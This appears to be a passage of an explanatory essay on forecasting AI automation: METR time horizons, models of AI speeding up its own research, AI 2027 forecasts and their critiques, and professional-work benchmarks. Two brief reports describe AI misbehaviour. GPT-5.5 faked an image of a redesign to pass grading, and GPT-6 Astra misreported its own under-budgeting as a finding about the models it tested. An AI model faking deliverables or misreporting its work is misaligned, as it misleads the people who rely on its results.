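There is no agreed horizon at which AI could take over a job. METR warns that even an eight-hour horizon wouldn't mean that AI could do a day of a typical professional's work, because the professional knows the project and deals with other people. Kwa and colleagues used a working month, which is a common target, but a month is a convenient round number and not the length of any real job. Moving the target to a working year adds just over a year to the forecast at the faster rate and two at the slower one. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how people share the chart to suggest that AI may soon replace many knowledge workers. That suggestion depends on a target horizon, which people usually leave unstated.

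Jobs also consist of many tasks, most of them short. An accountant may rarely do a month-long task that can't be divided into separate parts. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could do them at once. For work like that, an AI's reliability may matter more than the length of the tasks it can finish.

The required reliability can change the answer more than the choice between a month and a year. On the curve for Mythos Preview, the horizon is 16 hours at 50 percent reliability, about half an hour at 95 percent and four minutes at 99 percent. METR doesn't publish a 99 percent horizon, because measuring one would take many more short tasks and a few faulty tasks could ruin the measurement. The four-minute figure comes from extending the curve into a region with little data.

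Estimates of an AI's horizon depend on the curve used to describe how success falls as tasks get longer. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) examines a curve in which an AI runs the same risk of failing in every minute of human work. If its chance of success halves with each additional 16 hours, its 99 percent horizon would be 14 minutes and its 80 percent horizon just over five hours. But METR measured an 80 percent horizon of three hours, so success falls off sooner than a constant risk implies.

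How reliable an AI must be for a job also depends on how long its work takes to check. A programmer who can run a test in a second can accept an AI that fails half the time and try again when it does. If a lawyer has to read a whole contract to find a mistake, a 50 percent success rate may save no time.

### When models outgrow the tasks

METR is running short of tasks that the best models can't do. In version 1.1, it had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. The results therefore depend increasingly on how METR analyses them, as METR (2026) acknowledged in March. When it added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks. Readers can infer little about the model from an upper limit of 55 hours, because so few tasks are long enough to show where it would fail.

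It is hard to time people on longer tasks. The 2,529 hours in the original study would cover only 15 attempts at a task that takes a working month, and if half failed, as before, METR would have seven or eight usable times. A year-long task would be even harder to time, because at the recent rate the horizon would grow elevenfold while one person worked on it, and the models METR had meant to test would be long out of date.

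A reply in the online discussion *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* predicts that the difficulty of making long tasks will grow exponentially while the results become less meaningful, partly because most work that takes more than 16 hours isn't self-contained. It concludes that at some point the time horizon in its original form won't be worth maintaining.

One way to continue is to estimate how long tasks take people without timing anyone on them, as METR did for most of the tasks in its November update. *BRIDGE* (2026) uses a statistical model to estimate each task's difficulty from which AIs succeed at it, then converts that difficulty into human time using tasks that people have done. This is much cheaper than timing people, but it assumes that difficulty for AI rises with human time in the same way on long tasks as on short ones. Nguyen and Fithian's flat stretch shows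 that this relation can change, and nobody has timed enough month-long tasks to know whether it changes again.

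## Simulating how AI speeds up its own development

AI companies use AI to write code and run experiments, so better AI speeds up their research, and faster research produces better AI. Extending METR's trend leaves out this feedback loop, which may already be changing the trend. Several groups have simulated the loop since 2023. How much sooner the loop leads to the automation of cognitive work depends mainly on whether AI gets better at research faster than the research gets harder.

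### The loop as an equation

Tom Davidson's 2023 model splits AI research into many tasks. AI can do a fifth of them at one level of effective compute and all of them at a higher level, and the forecaster has to estimate the gap between those levels. According to the AI Futures Project, the amount of research in the model depends on the share of tasks that AI does, the computing power for running AI and the computing power for experiments. Research makes software more efficient, which raises effective compute and allows AI to do more of the tasks.

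A simple version of the growth equation behind such models is

growth rate of A = k × L^α × C^(1−α) × A^(−β).

A is the efficiency of AI software, L is research labor (human and AI), C is the computing power available for experiments, and k is a constant. The exponent α, between 0 and 1, sets how much labor matters compared with experiments. The exponent β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. As they get harder to find, progress keeps slowing at a company whose staff and chips stay the same.

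Suppose that AI does all of the research and the number of chips stays fixed. Doubling the efficiency of the software lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so L grows in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(α−β), and each doubling of A takes 2^(β−α) times as long as the one before. Doublings get shorter if α is greater than β and longer if α is smaller.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) starts with the case where experiments are no constraint, so α is 1. It uses r for 1/β, which is the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done doubles. Doublings then get shorter if r is above 1. In its toy example, progress consists of papers, and each AI researcher writes one a month. Every doubling of efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, but the next doubling takes more papers:

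| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers needed, tripling each time | Months | Papers needed, rising by half | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

Research gets harder in both cases, but progress slows down when the number of papers triples and speeds up when it rises by half. In the second case, the infinitely many doublings would take eight months in total, although physical limits would end the process before then.

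Progress could be fast for a while even if it were slowing down. If the first doubling took a month and r were 0.7, each doubling would take 35 percent longer than the last, but software would still improve about thirtyfold within a year. If r were 3, each doubling would take 37 percent less time than the last.

Davidson and Houlden use the same condition in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, which also holds the supply of chips fixed. They estimate r mainly from how quickly the computing needed to reach a given performance has fallen, then raise the estimate because better software also gives AI new abilities. They count every gain as extra researchers working in parallel. The AI Futures Project thinks this unit is unnatural, because a researcher with better judgment is not much like two average ones.

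There is little evidence on r. Forethought relies on estimates by Epoch AI, which compared gains in efficiency with growth in the number of researchers. The central estimate for image recognition was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. The central estimates for other software were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Most of these estimates are above 1, but this software is not much like an AI researcher.

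### The computing needed for experiments

The condition is harder to meet when progress also depends on experiments. With a fixed supply of chips, r has to be above 1/α, where α is the weight of labor. If labor has a weight of 0.6 and experiments 0.4, the threshold is 1.67, which is higher than Epoch AI's central estimate for image recognition. That estimate may also be too high, because it is calculated as if researchers' labor produced all of the progress, when some probably came from increased computing power for experiments.

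Forethought's main answer is that better algorithms also reduce the computing power experiments need. If every doubling of A halved the computing power needed per experiment, the same chips could run twice as many experiments, and the threshold would return to 1. This seems plausible for tests on small models, but less so for experiments that require a full-size training run. Training a new model can also take months, which limits how short the doublings can get unless training runs become shorter too.

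The supply of automated researchers, on the other hand, could be huge. Forethought estimates that the chips used to train a leading model in 2025 could later run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. A rough guess is that full automation would cut the time software takes to double in efficiency from six months to one or two. But the first AI able to do the work might take thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case ten million copies would do only as much as a few thousand people.

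### The slowest step

A common objection is that research goes only as fast as its slowest step. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If 1 percent of the work must still be done at human speed, research as a whole can't go more than 100 times faster, however fast the other 99 percent becomes.

*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* applies this to the takeoff forecast published with *AI 2027*, where takeoff means the period between the automation of coding and superintelligence. The forecast estimates how long people would need for each step without AI or extra computing power, and how much AI would speed them up:

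| Step | Human research time | Speed-up at the start | Time at that speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 3.4 years | 5 | 8 months |
| To an AI far better than any human researcher | 19 years | 25 | 9 months |
| To superintelligence in every field | 95 years | 250 | 5 months |

More than a century of research fits into less than two years, and the forecast is even faster because the speed-up keeps rising within each step. The essay's objection is that AI research includes many activities, such as cleaning data, designing tests and managing training runs, and that some will be hard to automate.

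The AI Futures Project had already answered part of this. It argued that AI could more than double the speed of research by choosing much better experiments, even if running experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI can't speed that up. The essay replies that choosing good experiments is an advanced skill that AI will probably acquire late.

A reader made the stronger reply that a superhuman AI researcher, as *AI 2027* defines it, has to do the best human's job 30 times faster and in 30 times as many copies, so it can't have a weakness serious enough to hold the work back. The essay's author conceded that the argument had depended mainly on misunderstanding the milestones.

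The slowest step still matters, but it affects when AI becomes a superhuman researcher more than how fast progress is afterwards. To reach that milestone, the AI has to master the last few, hardest activities, and the 3.4 years that *AI 2027* allows for this is largely guesswork. After that, computing power for experiments limits progress. The same reader guessed that a typical researcher at an AI company gets a tenth as much out of that computing power as the best one does, and that an AI could be another hundred times better than the best. The second guess goes well beyond the data, which cover only human researchers.

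### Two methods for *AI 2027*

In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when that takeoff would start. Their milestone for the start was a superhuman coder, an AI that does AI coding tasks 30 times as fast as a company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 times as many copies of it as it has engineers, using 5 percent of its computing power. This milestone is stricter than the later Automated Coder (AC) milestone.

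Their simpler method extends METR's trend from 15 minutes, the 80 percent time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The horizon doubles every 4.5 months at first. Lifland and Jurkovic each gave roughly equal chances to a constant doubling time and to one that shrinks by 10 percent with each doubling, and a tenth of the probability to a slowdown. Each also had to guess what horizon a superhuman coder needs. These are the dates from their central values, before AI speeds up any research:

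| Required horizon | Doublings | Constant doubling time | Shrinking doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months of work (Jurkovic) | 10 | December 2028 | August 2027 |
| 10 years of work (Lifland) | 16 | April 2031 | April 2028 |

Lifland's requirement is 80 times as long as Jurkovic's, but if each doubling takes less time than the last, it delays the date by only eight months. The full simulation also adds about four months for AI to become fast and cheap enough, and subtracts about one because companies' internal models are ahead of their public ones. It then shortens the wait because AI speeds up research. By the time a superhuman coder arrives, algorithms improve 5.5 times as fast in Jurkovic's version and 8.5 times as fast in Lifland's.

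Lifland put more weight on the other method, benchmarks and gaps. It starts when AI matches the best people on RE-Bench, a set of short AI research tasks, and adds the time needed to master what those tasks leave out. The forecasting company FutureSearch contributed estimates too. These are the median gaps, in months of progress at the 2024 rate:

| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
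| Tasks that take about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague goals and no automatic feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Speed and cost | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

With these inputs, the same model gave medians of 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, which compares the three, warns that it is hard to consider every factor when forecasting within a model. *Comments on AI 2027* includes the objection that people are bad at listing gaps, because they keep finding new ones after AI crosses the old ones. The row for anything overlooked allows for this, but forecasters have to guess how much they have missed.

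### Why the most likely year came before the medians

The medians came after the most likely year because most of the inputs are skewed. For the gap in handling vague goals, Lifland gave an 80 percent interval of 0.8 to 45 months. The simulation uses a lognormal curve, meaning that the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve. On that curve, the most likely length is about two weeks, the median is six months, and the average is 21 months. When a simulation adds several such gaps, many runs finish early and close together, while the slow runs spread over decades.

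Lifland revised both methods in May 2025, after comments from Peter Johnson:

| Lifland's forecast of a superhuman coder | Most likely year | Median | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizons, April | 2026 | August 2027 | October 2025 to 2039 |
| Time horizons, May | 2027 | February 2029 | April 2026 to 2052 |
| Benchmarks and gaps, April | 2027 | December 2028 | December 2025 to after 2050 |
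| Benchmarks and gaps, May | 2027 or 2028 | March 2030 | February 2026 to 2095 |

The biggest change was a better treatment of diminishing returns, which added 13 months to the time-horizon model's median and eight months to the other model's. Lifland had suspected in April that the models' forecasts were too early, and his overall median was already 2030.

### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a critique of the forecast and its code. It mainly criticized the curve in which each doubling of the horizon takes less time than the last. The curve's infinitely many doublings take 45 months in total, so the horizon becomes infinite around the end of 2028 whatever its starting value. One reader set the starting horizon to 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, and the simulation still gave 2026 as the most likely year.

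Lifland and Jurkovic reply on their forecast page that anyone who starts from a much shorter horizon should also lower the chance that doubling times are already shrinking. That is reasonable, but the code didn't make this adjustment automatically. The AI Futures Project also defends such curves on theoretical grounds, arguing that if AI will one day beat people at tasks of any length, its horizon has to become infinite at some point.

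However, that argument doesn't give a date, which depends on the 10 percent figure that the April version treated as certain. If each doubling took 5 percent less time than the last, the horizon would become infinite in September 2032, and at 15 percent, in September 2027. METR's eleven data points are also too few to show which curve is right. Two accelerating curves that titotal fitted to them match about equally well, but by 2030 one gives an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of only a few months.

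titotal also ran the research speed-up backward. Jurkovic's version implied that AI was progressing about two thirds faster in 2025 than in 2022, but Jurkovic himself thought that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3 to 30 percent. And although Lifland and Jurkovic had fitted a curve to RE-Bench scores, the simulation used their own guesses about when AI would match the best people.

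Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding mistakes. They accepted that it might be better to drop RE-Bench, and that a chart they had shared widely did not show a typical run of the model. They still considered a superhuman coder by 2027 a serious possibility and challenged critics to build something better. They first said the critique wouldn't change their medians much, but later added that it might. In July, Lifland moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model.

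The critique is convincing about the curve, so the model is weak evidence for 2027 in particular. But the critique doesn't support very late dates either. When titotal extended METR's original, slower trend in a straight line, the trend reached Jurkovic's required horizon in 2031 and Lifland's in 2035. Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether an AI with a long horizon on METR's tasks could do the job.

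### How fast events have followed the scenario

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress had been about 65 percent as fast as in the scenario. The best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5 percent, compared with 85 percent in the scenario. But OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

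The 65 percent figure depends on how the predictions are grouped. Seven of the 15 concerned computing power, so the project averaged over categories to keep those seven from dominating the result. A plain average of all 15 gives 75 percent.

The chart that titotal had criticized also affected the scoring. The 80 percent time horizon was growing at 66 percent of the pace on the chart, but at 104 percent of the pace in typical model runs that produced a superhuman coder in March 2027. Checking only the chart would have made the forecast look far too fast.

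At 65 percent of the scenario's speed, takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The AI Futures Project expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly in later years, so it moved takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Its August estimate of 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's speed would make these dates earlier.

### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the group replaced both methods with the AI Futures Model, which has three stages. The first stage, which ends with an AC, still extends METR's trend, but the horizon now grows with effective compute rather than with time. The horizon therefore grows more slowly if growth in the supply of chips or researchers slows, and faster if AI speeds up research.

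The second stage runs from an Automated Coder (AC) to a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). Automated coding lets a company carry out experiments faster, but it soon runs short of computing power for them. Further progress then depends on research taste, the skill of choosing experiments that yield more information for the same computing power. The length of this stage depends on how good AI's research taste is when coding is automated and how fast it improves.

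In the third stage, AI improves itself without human researchers, passing Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) on the way to superintelligence. The project defines superintelligence as an AI whose lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional. A version of the earlier condition applies at this stage. If research taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find, each doubling of research speed takes less time than the last, even without more chips.

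In the *AI 2027* takeoff model, each doubling took about 70 percent as long as the one before. In the new model, with Lifland's central values, each doubling takes 20 percent longer than the one before if taste is the only thing improving. Doublings get shorter in 38 percent of the new model's runs, and 17 percent of runs are at least as explosive as *AI 2027*. Among runs in which a superhuman coder arrives in 2027, 35 percent are that explosive, partly because the same inputs speed up both the coder's arrival and the takeoff.

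### Why the date moved five years

With Lifland's central values and shrinking doublings, the old time-horizon model gave January 2027 for a superhuman coder. The new one gave December 2031. The AI Futures Project breaks down the difference roughly as follows:

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it can do all the coding | 2 years |
| Experiments need computing power | 1 year |
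| The leading company's chips and staff grow more slowly | 1 year |
| New values for other inputs, mostly about time horizons | 1 year |

Only about 0.6 of the five years came from new evidence that 80 percent horizons had grown more slowly than expected. Nearly all of the rest came from rethinking how research works.

Two of the old model's mistakes appear in the growth equation, and both make the feedback stronger. In the old model, if AI doubled the speed of research, software would improve twice as fast forever. That amounts to setting β to zero, so that ideas never get harder to find. Labor was also the only input to software progress, which sets α to 1.

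The code also contained an error. It was meant to raise the research speed-up gradually from about 1.1 to 8.5, passing 1.87 at the halfway point, but it gave 3.06 there. In the benchmarks-and-gaps version, this error alone had made the median about nine months earlier, and nobody corrected the public description until December.

### Allowing for what the model leaves out

With Lifland's inputs, the new model's median for an AC was late 2030. For his final forecast, he moved the median about a year and a half later, to mid-2032, mainly to account for unknown mistakes and the chance that companies run short of training data. His 10th percentile was mid-2027, and his 90th percentile was 2085, compared with 2062 in the model.

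For TED-AI he adjusted in the other direction and put his median at the start of 2035, a year and a half before the model's. The model doesn't include AI speeding up chip design, chip production or the wider economy, and he thought these speedups would shorten takeoff.

Kokotajlo kept the model's median, which for him was late 2029, and widened the distribution on both sides. He gave a 9 percent chance that AI would take off by the end of 2026 and a 6 percent chance that there would be no AGI even in 2050. That puts his 10th percentile around the start of 2027 and his 90th before 2050. He also reported that his intuition put an AC sooner than the model did, and that he had mostly gone with the model's forecast.

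One choice of curve changed the forecast by about as much as the whole revision did. When Kokotajlo replaced the shrinking doubling times with a constant one and kept his other inputs the same, his forecast for the AC moved from 2029 to 2034. With a constant doubling time of four months, close to the recent rate, the forecast was 2030.

### The move back in April 2026

Three months later, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved the forecasts in the other direction, to earlier dates. Kokotajlo's median for an AC went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for TED-AI also moved about a year and a half earlier.

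This time the revision came mostly from new evidence. METR had released its larger set of tasks, and new models, including Claude Opus 4.6, had continued the fast trend. Kokotajlo therefore cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo and colleagues also gave a little weight to the fact that researchers at AI companies were still predicting early automation.

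The remaining reason was more of a judgment. Opus 4.6 impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered his estimate of the 80 percent horizon an AC would need from three years to one. At a constant doubling time of four months, that moves the AC's forecast arrival about six months earlier. This update is odd because a model's performance doesn't directly show how long a horizon the job requires.

### Uncertainty that one simulation doesn't show

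A simulation produces its interval by varying the inputs while keeping the equations the same, so the interval doesn't reflect the chance that the equations are wrong. Between April and December 2025, Lifland's versions of the models forecast a superhuman coder in 2027, 2028, 2029, 2030 and 2031, although the evidence had changed little. Treating experiments differently could add a year, which a reader who had seen only one version couldn't have known.

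The intervals were more robust to revision than the medians. The first interval, from October 2025 to 2039, included every later median, but one month of revisions moved its late end to 2052. For a decision that depends on whether automation comes in 2028 or 2031, the spread between versions is at least as informative as any one version's median.

Unknown mistakes can also make a forecast too late. Lifland adds time to his forecasts to allow for such mistakes, which helped in 2025, when the corrected models gave later dates. But by April 2026 his median, even with the extra time, was earlier than the model's unadjusted output had been in December 2025.

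The horizon an AC needs is still one of the weakest inputs. Kokotajlo wondered in December whether a month would be enough or whether it would take a hundred years, and METR's measurements can't be used to settle this. He thought that measurements of how much AI speeds up programmers would have been a better basis if someone had collected them regularly. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues added a version of the model based on this speedup, because they were much surer how large a speedup would amount to an AC than how long a horizon would.

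## From test scores to whole jobs

The AI Futures Model is mostly about a few AI companies automating their own research. Most cognitive work happens elsewhere, in places such as banks, law firms and government offices. Forecasting when AI will automate that work requires connecting AI's test scores with what people do in their jobs. Economists were trying to do this nearly ten years before ChatGPT.

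### Adding up tasks

The usual method is to divide each occupation into tasks, judge which tasks a machine could do, and add up the results, weighting each occupation by its employment or wages. The tasks usually come from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes about 900 occupations and 19,000 tasks.

Carl Frey and Michael Osborne made forecasts of this kind famous with *The Future of Employment* (2013), although they judged whole occupations instead of tasks. With a group of machine learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations as automatable or not, then trained a statistical model to predict those labels from nine O*NET ratings, such as how much persuasion or finger dexterity a job takes. They applied the model to 702 occupations. Those it rated more than 70 percent likely to be automatable made up 47 percent of US employment, and Frey and Osborne thought machines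 might be able to do these jobs within a decade or two. Accountants scored 94 percent, yet the United States employed more of them ten years later. Frey and Osborne estimated what machines could do and made no prediction about employment, so this isn't strictly a failed forecast.

In 2016 Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn redid the estimate for the OECD, using survey answers about what individual workers do. They put only 9 percent of US jobs at high risk, because most people in the occupations the earlier estimate had rated high-risk also did tasks that machines couldn't, such as dealing with customers.

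Tyna Eloundou of OpenAI and three colleagues applied the task method to language models in *GPTs are GPTs* (2023). They counted a task as exposed if a language model, or software built on one, could at least halve the time it takes a person without lowering quality. About 80 percent of US workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and about 19 percent had at least half. The paper gave no dates, and its scores don't distinguish between a worker who gets twice as much done and one who loses the job.

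These scores are opinions about what AI can do, and measurements are still scarce. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matches 29 AI tests to the O*NET list and finds they cover 924 of 18,797 tasks, or about 5 percent. The tests reach 29 of 36 occupations in computing and mathematics, but only 12 of 89 healthcare practitioner occupations.

### Two tests on professional work

Since 2025, researchers have tested AI on work that professionals do for a living. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test from OpenAI, covers 44 mainly digital occupations in which Americans earn a total of $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as preparing a price quote for a buyer of medical equipment. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals compared the AI's work with an expert's without being told which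 was which.

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, instead collected 240 completed projects, mostly from freelancers on the platform Upwork, and gave AI the same instructions and files the freelancers had used. Three evaluators decided by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
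|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Research, writing, spreadsheets | Design, video, audio, 3D models |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Best score, autumn 2025 | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 4% |
| Best score, July 2026 | | 15.8% |

*What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a comparison of the two tests for Epoch AI, is the source of the February scores. Taken at face value, that month's GDPval scores implied that AI could already do most office work, while the Remote Labor Index scores implied that it could do almost none. The projects in the index are longer, and they lean toward multimedia because evaluators had to be able to judge the results by looking or listening. In the first round, evaluators called almost half of the AI's work poor and over a third incomplete. One video was 8 seconds long, although the client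 had wanted 8 minutes.

Claude Fable 5 achieved the July score, which the Center for AI Safety announced in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Part of the increase came from a better setup. At launch, each project had a budget of $30, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, and a time limit of one hour, according to Brand and Burnham. By July, an agent had up to 24 hours and a second agent to criticize its work, and Fable 5 had a budget of $150. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also had the longer time limit and the critic but scored only 8.3 and 6.3 percent, so the model clearly matters too.

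If Fable 5 had used its whole budget on every project, each acceptable result would have cost about $950, compared with the average of $633 that freelancers charged. Most attempts probably cost less than the limit, but AI can still pass a test like this before it becomes the cheaper way to do the work.

A forecaster could get a date from these scores by extending the trend in the odds of success (successes divided by failures). The odds on the Remote Labor Index rose about sevenfold in the eight months to July. At that rate, AI would complete half of the projects by early 2027 and 90 percent by late 2027. This forecast is flimsy because it rests on two scores measured with different setups, but it would be easy to check.

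The index also casts doubt on using METR's time horizons for work in general. AI was no less likely to succeed on projects that had taken people longer. It can write a long program in minutes but may fail to transcribe a short piece of music. If tasks outside software don't get harder for AI as they take people longer, a forecaster can't use a time horizon of one month to predict when AI will be able to do the work of designers or architects.

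Forecasters also can't save money by having AI do the grading. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that ranked the models correctly but gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9 percent, nearly three times what people gave it. For one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a redesigned bathroom, and a judge has to open the 3D file to notice. A third-party version of GDPval also uses an AI judge, but it compares models with each other, so its scores don't show how the models compare with a person. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 led a later edition by over 100 points, which means the judge would prefer its work to Fable 5's about 64 percent of the time.

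### From a finished task to a job

Like METR's tasks, the work in both tests is self-contained, and the AI gets everything it needs to know at the start. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when they got less context. Brand and Burnham therefore expect that even if models got near-perfect scores, professionals would delegate work to them and check it, much as programmers now do, rather than have their jobs automated.

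Epoch AI gave AI models some of its own regular work, such as planning research and designing graphics, and graded the results by the standards it uses for employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The best models met 65 percent of the requirements, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. In one case, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too small a budget, so 22 percent of runs produced no answer, and then reported this as a finding about those models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise with newer models, and none met the standard. However, Epoch had dropped the task of making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time and staff had begun giving that work to AI.

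Work that fails half the time can still be useful. Patwardhan and colleagues consider an expert who tries the AI first and does the task personally if the result isn't good enough. The expected time is then

time to check + (chance of failure × time to do it personally).

For a seven-hour task that takes an hour to check, a 47.6 percent success rate cuts the expert's time to 4.7 hours, and a 74 percent rate cuts it to 2.8 hours. For a 29-hour project, a 15.8 percent success rate saves only about an eighth of the expert's time, even if checking takes just an hour.

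### Why 90 percent of the tasks isn't 90 percent of the work

Suppose an audit consists of ten required tasks. Nine of them, such as matching invoices to payments, take an hour each. The tenth, questioning the client's managers about the accounts, takes 11 hours. An AI that does the first nine has automated 90 percent of the tasks but saves only 9 of the 20 hours, or 45 percent. If the auditor spends ten minutes checking the AI's work on each of the nine, the audit takes 12.5 hours and the saving falls to 37.5 percent.

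The auditor can now do 1.6 times as many audits. If audits become cheaper and clients order 60 percent more of them, the firm needs as many auditors as before.

Amdahl's law applies here too. If AI saves a share s of the hours, each worker produces 1/(1 − s) times as much: twice as much at 50 percent, 10 times at 90 percent and 100 times at 99 percent. The biggest effects come when AI takes over the last slow tasks, so employment could look fairly normal until shortly before a job disappears.

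The example's weak point is its assumption that every audit needs the interviews. If the rest of the work became nearly free, firms might check every transaction a client ever made and ask the managers far less. Similarly, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thinks Claude Opus 4.6 could automate less than half of AI researchers' work, and so less than double their productivity, unless they switch to projects that can use huge amounts of basic engineering.

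### Extending the revenue trend

Another method uses AI companies' revenue instead of tasks. AI Futures Project describes it as extending that revenue until it makes up most of the world economy, on the theory that customers wouldn't pay so much unless AI did most of the work. In December 2025 the leading companies were taking in about $20 billion a year, and their revenue was growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate, the 5,000-fold growth needed to reach $100 trillion a year would take log(5,000) ÷ log(4.1), or about six years, until the end of 2031.

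Revenue then grew faster than that. The trend implied about $46 billion a year by July 2026, but OpenAI and Anthropic alone had passed $100 billion by then. Starting from $100 billion in July, the date depends on which year's growth continues:

| Growth per year | When revenue grew this fast | Revenue reaches $100 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2-fold | 2024 | Mid-2032 |
| 4.7-fold | 2025 | Start of 2031 |
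| 8-fold | Early 2026 | Late 2029 |

The growth rates come from Todd, who attributes the acceleration mainly to Anthropic. Its revenue had been growing about tenfold a year while OpenAI's grew three- to fourfold, so total growth rose as Anthropic's share did. He doubted that Anthropic could keep up its pace once it had no more market share to win. Fortune reported in November that Anthropic's revenue had grown 47 percent in the third quarter, after 144 percent in the second. Growth of 47 percent a quarter compounds to 4.7-fold a year, so Anthropic's growth, at least, is back to the industry's 2025 rate.

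The AI Futures Project concedes that the method is somewhat silly, since every earlier technology sector that grew this fast eventually leveled off. AI might be an exception because in principle it can do any kind of work. But even a gradual slowdown could keep revenue from reaching the target. If revenue grows 4.7-fold in the first year and the number of doublings then falls by a quarter each year, it levels off at about $49 trillion.

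A shortage of chips could also cause a slowdown. Todd estimates that all the world's computing power could do the work of about 100 million people at GPT-5's level. At $50 an hour and 2,000 hours a year, that work would be worth $10 trillion a year. To earn ten times as much, companies would need many more chips, or AI whose work is worth far more per hour.

Revenue is also an unclear measure of automation. Competition can keep prices far below the value of the work, so revenue could understate how much has been automated. But Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, expect the first trillion dollars to come from a few sectors where advanced AI pays off best, such as chip design and quantitative trading. Revenue could then grow fifty-fold from its 2025 level while most offices changed little.

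### The case for slow adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products, and adopting them, and they think adoption can go only as fast as people and institutions change. Factory owners gained little when they replaced steam engines with electric motors. The gains came some forty years later, after they had redesigned their buildings and the way people worked in them. Narayanan and Kapoor also give little weight to test scores, because answering bar exam questions is different from a lawyer's daily work. They expect people to keep control of AI and to spend more of their working time supervising it.

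In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025), the economist Daron Acemoglu forecast very low growth from AI by adding up the savings from automating individual tasks. Roughly 20 percent of US work is exposed to AI, and he assumed that companies could profitably automate 23 percent of that work within ten years, or 4.6 percent of all work. If automation cuts the cost of those tasks by an average of about 14.4 percent, productivity rises by 0.046 × 0.144, or about 0.66 percent over the whole decade.

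That result is no more reliable than its inputs. The 23 percent comes from a study of computer vision, and the savings come from experiments with early language models. If companies automated all of the exposed work and saved 35 percent, the same multiplication would give 7 percent, which is about what Goldman Sachs forecast for global GDP in 2023. Neither calculation includes the effect of an AI that can do a whole job.

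Ege Erdil's case for timelines of several decades is different, because he thinks the abilities themselves will take that long to develop. He thinks AI still lacks several skills that remote work requires, such as staying coherent over a long project. AI has gained new abilities by using vastly more computing power, and companies can't keep increasing that power at the recent pace for long. He also doubts that automated research could make up for a shortage of chips. But unlike Narayanan and Kapoor, he expects explosive economic growth once AI can replace workers.

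The main reply to the comparison with electricity is that businesses had to rebuild around motors, while an AI that could do everything a remote employee does would fit into that employee's existing role. It could use the same email and software, and help the business start using it. Mazeika and colleagues add that displaced workers may not find new tasks as they did in the past. People who did arithmetic for a living could learn work that a calculator couldn't do, but an AI general enough to do all of today's remote work could probably learn the new jobs too.

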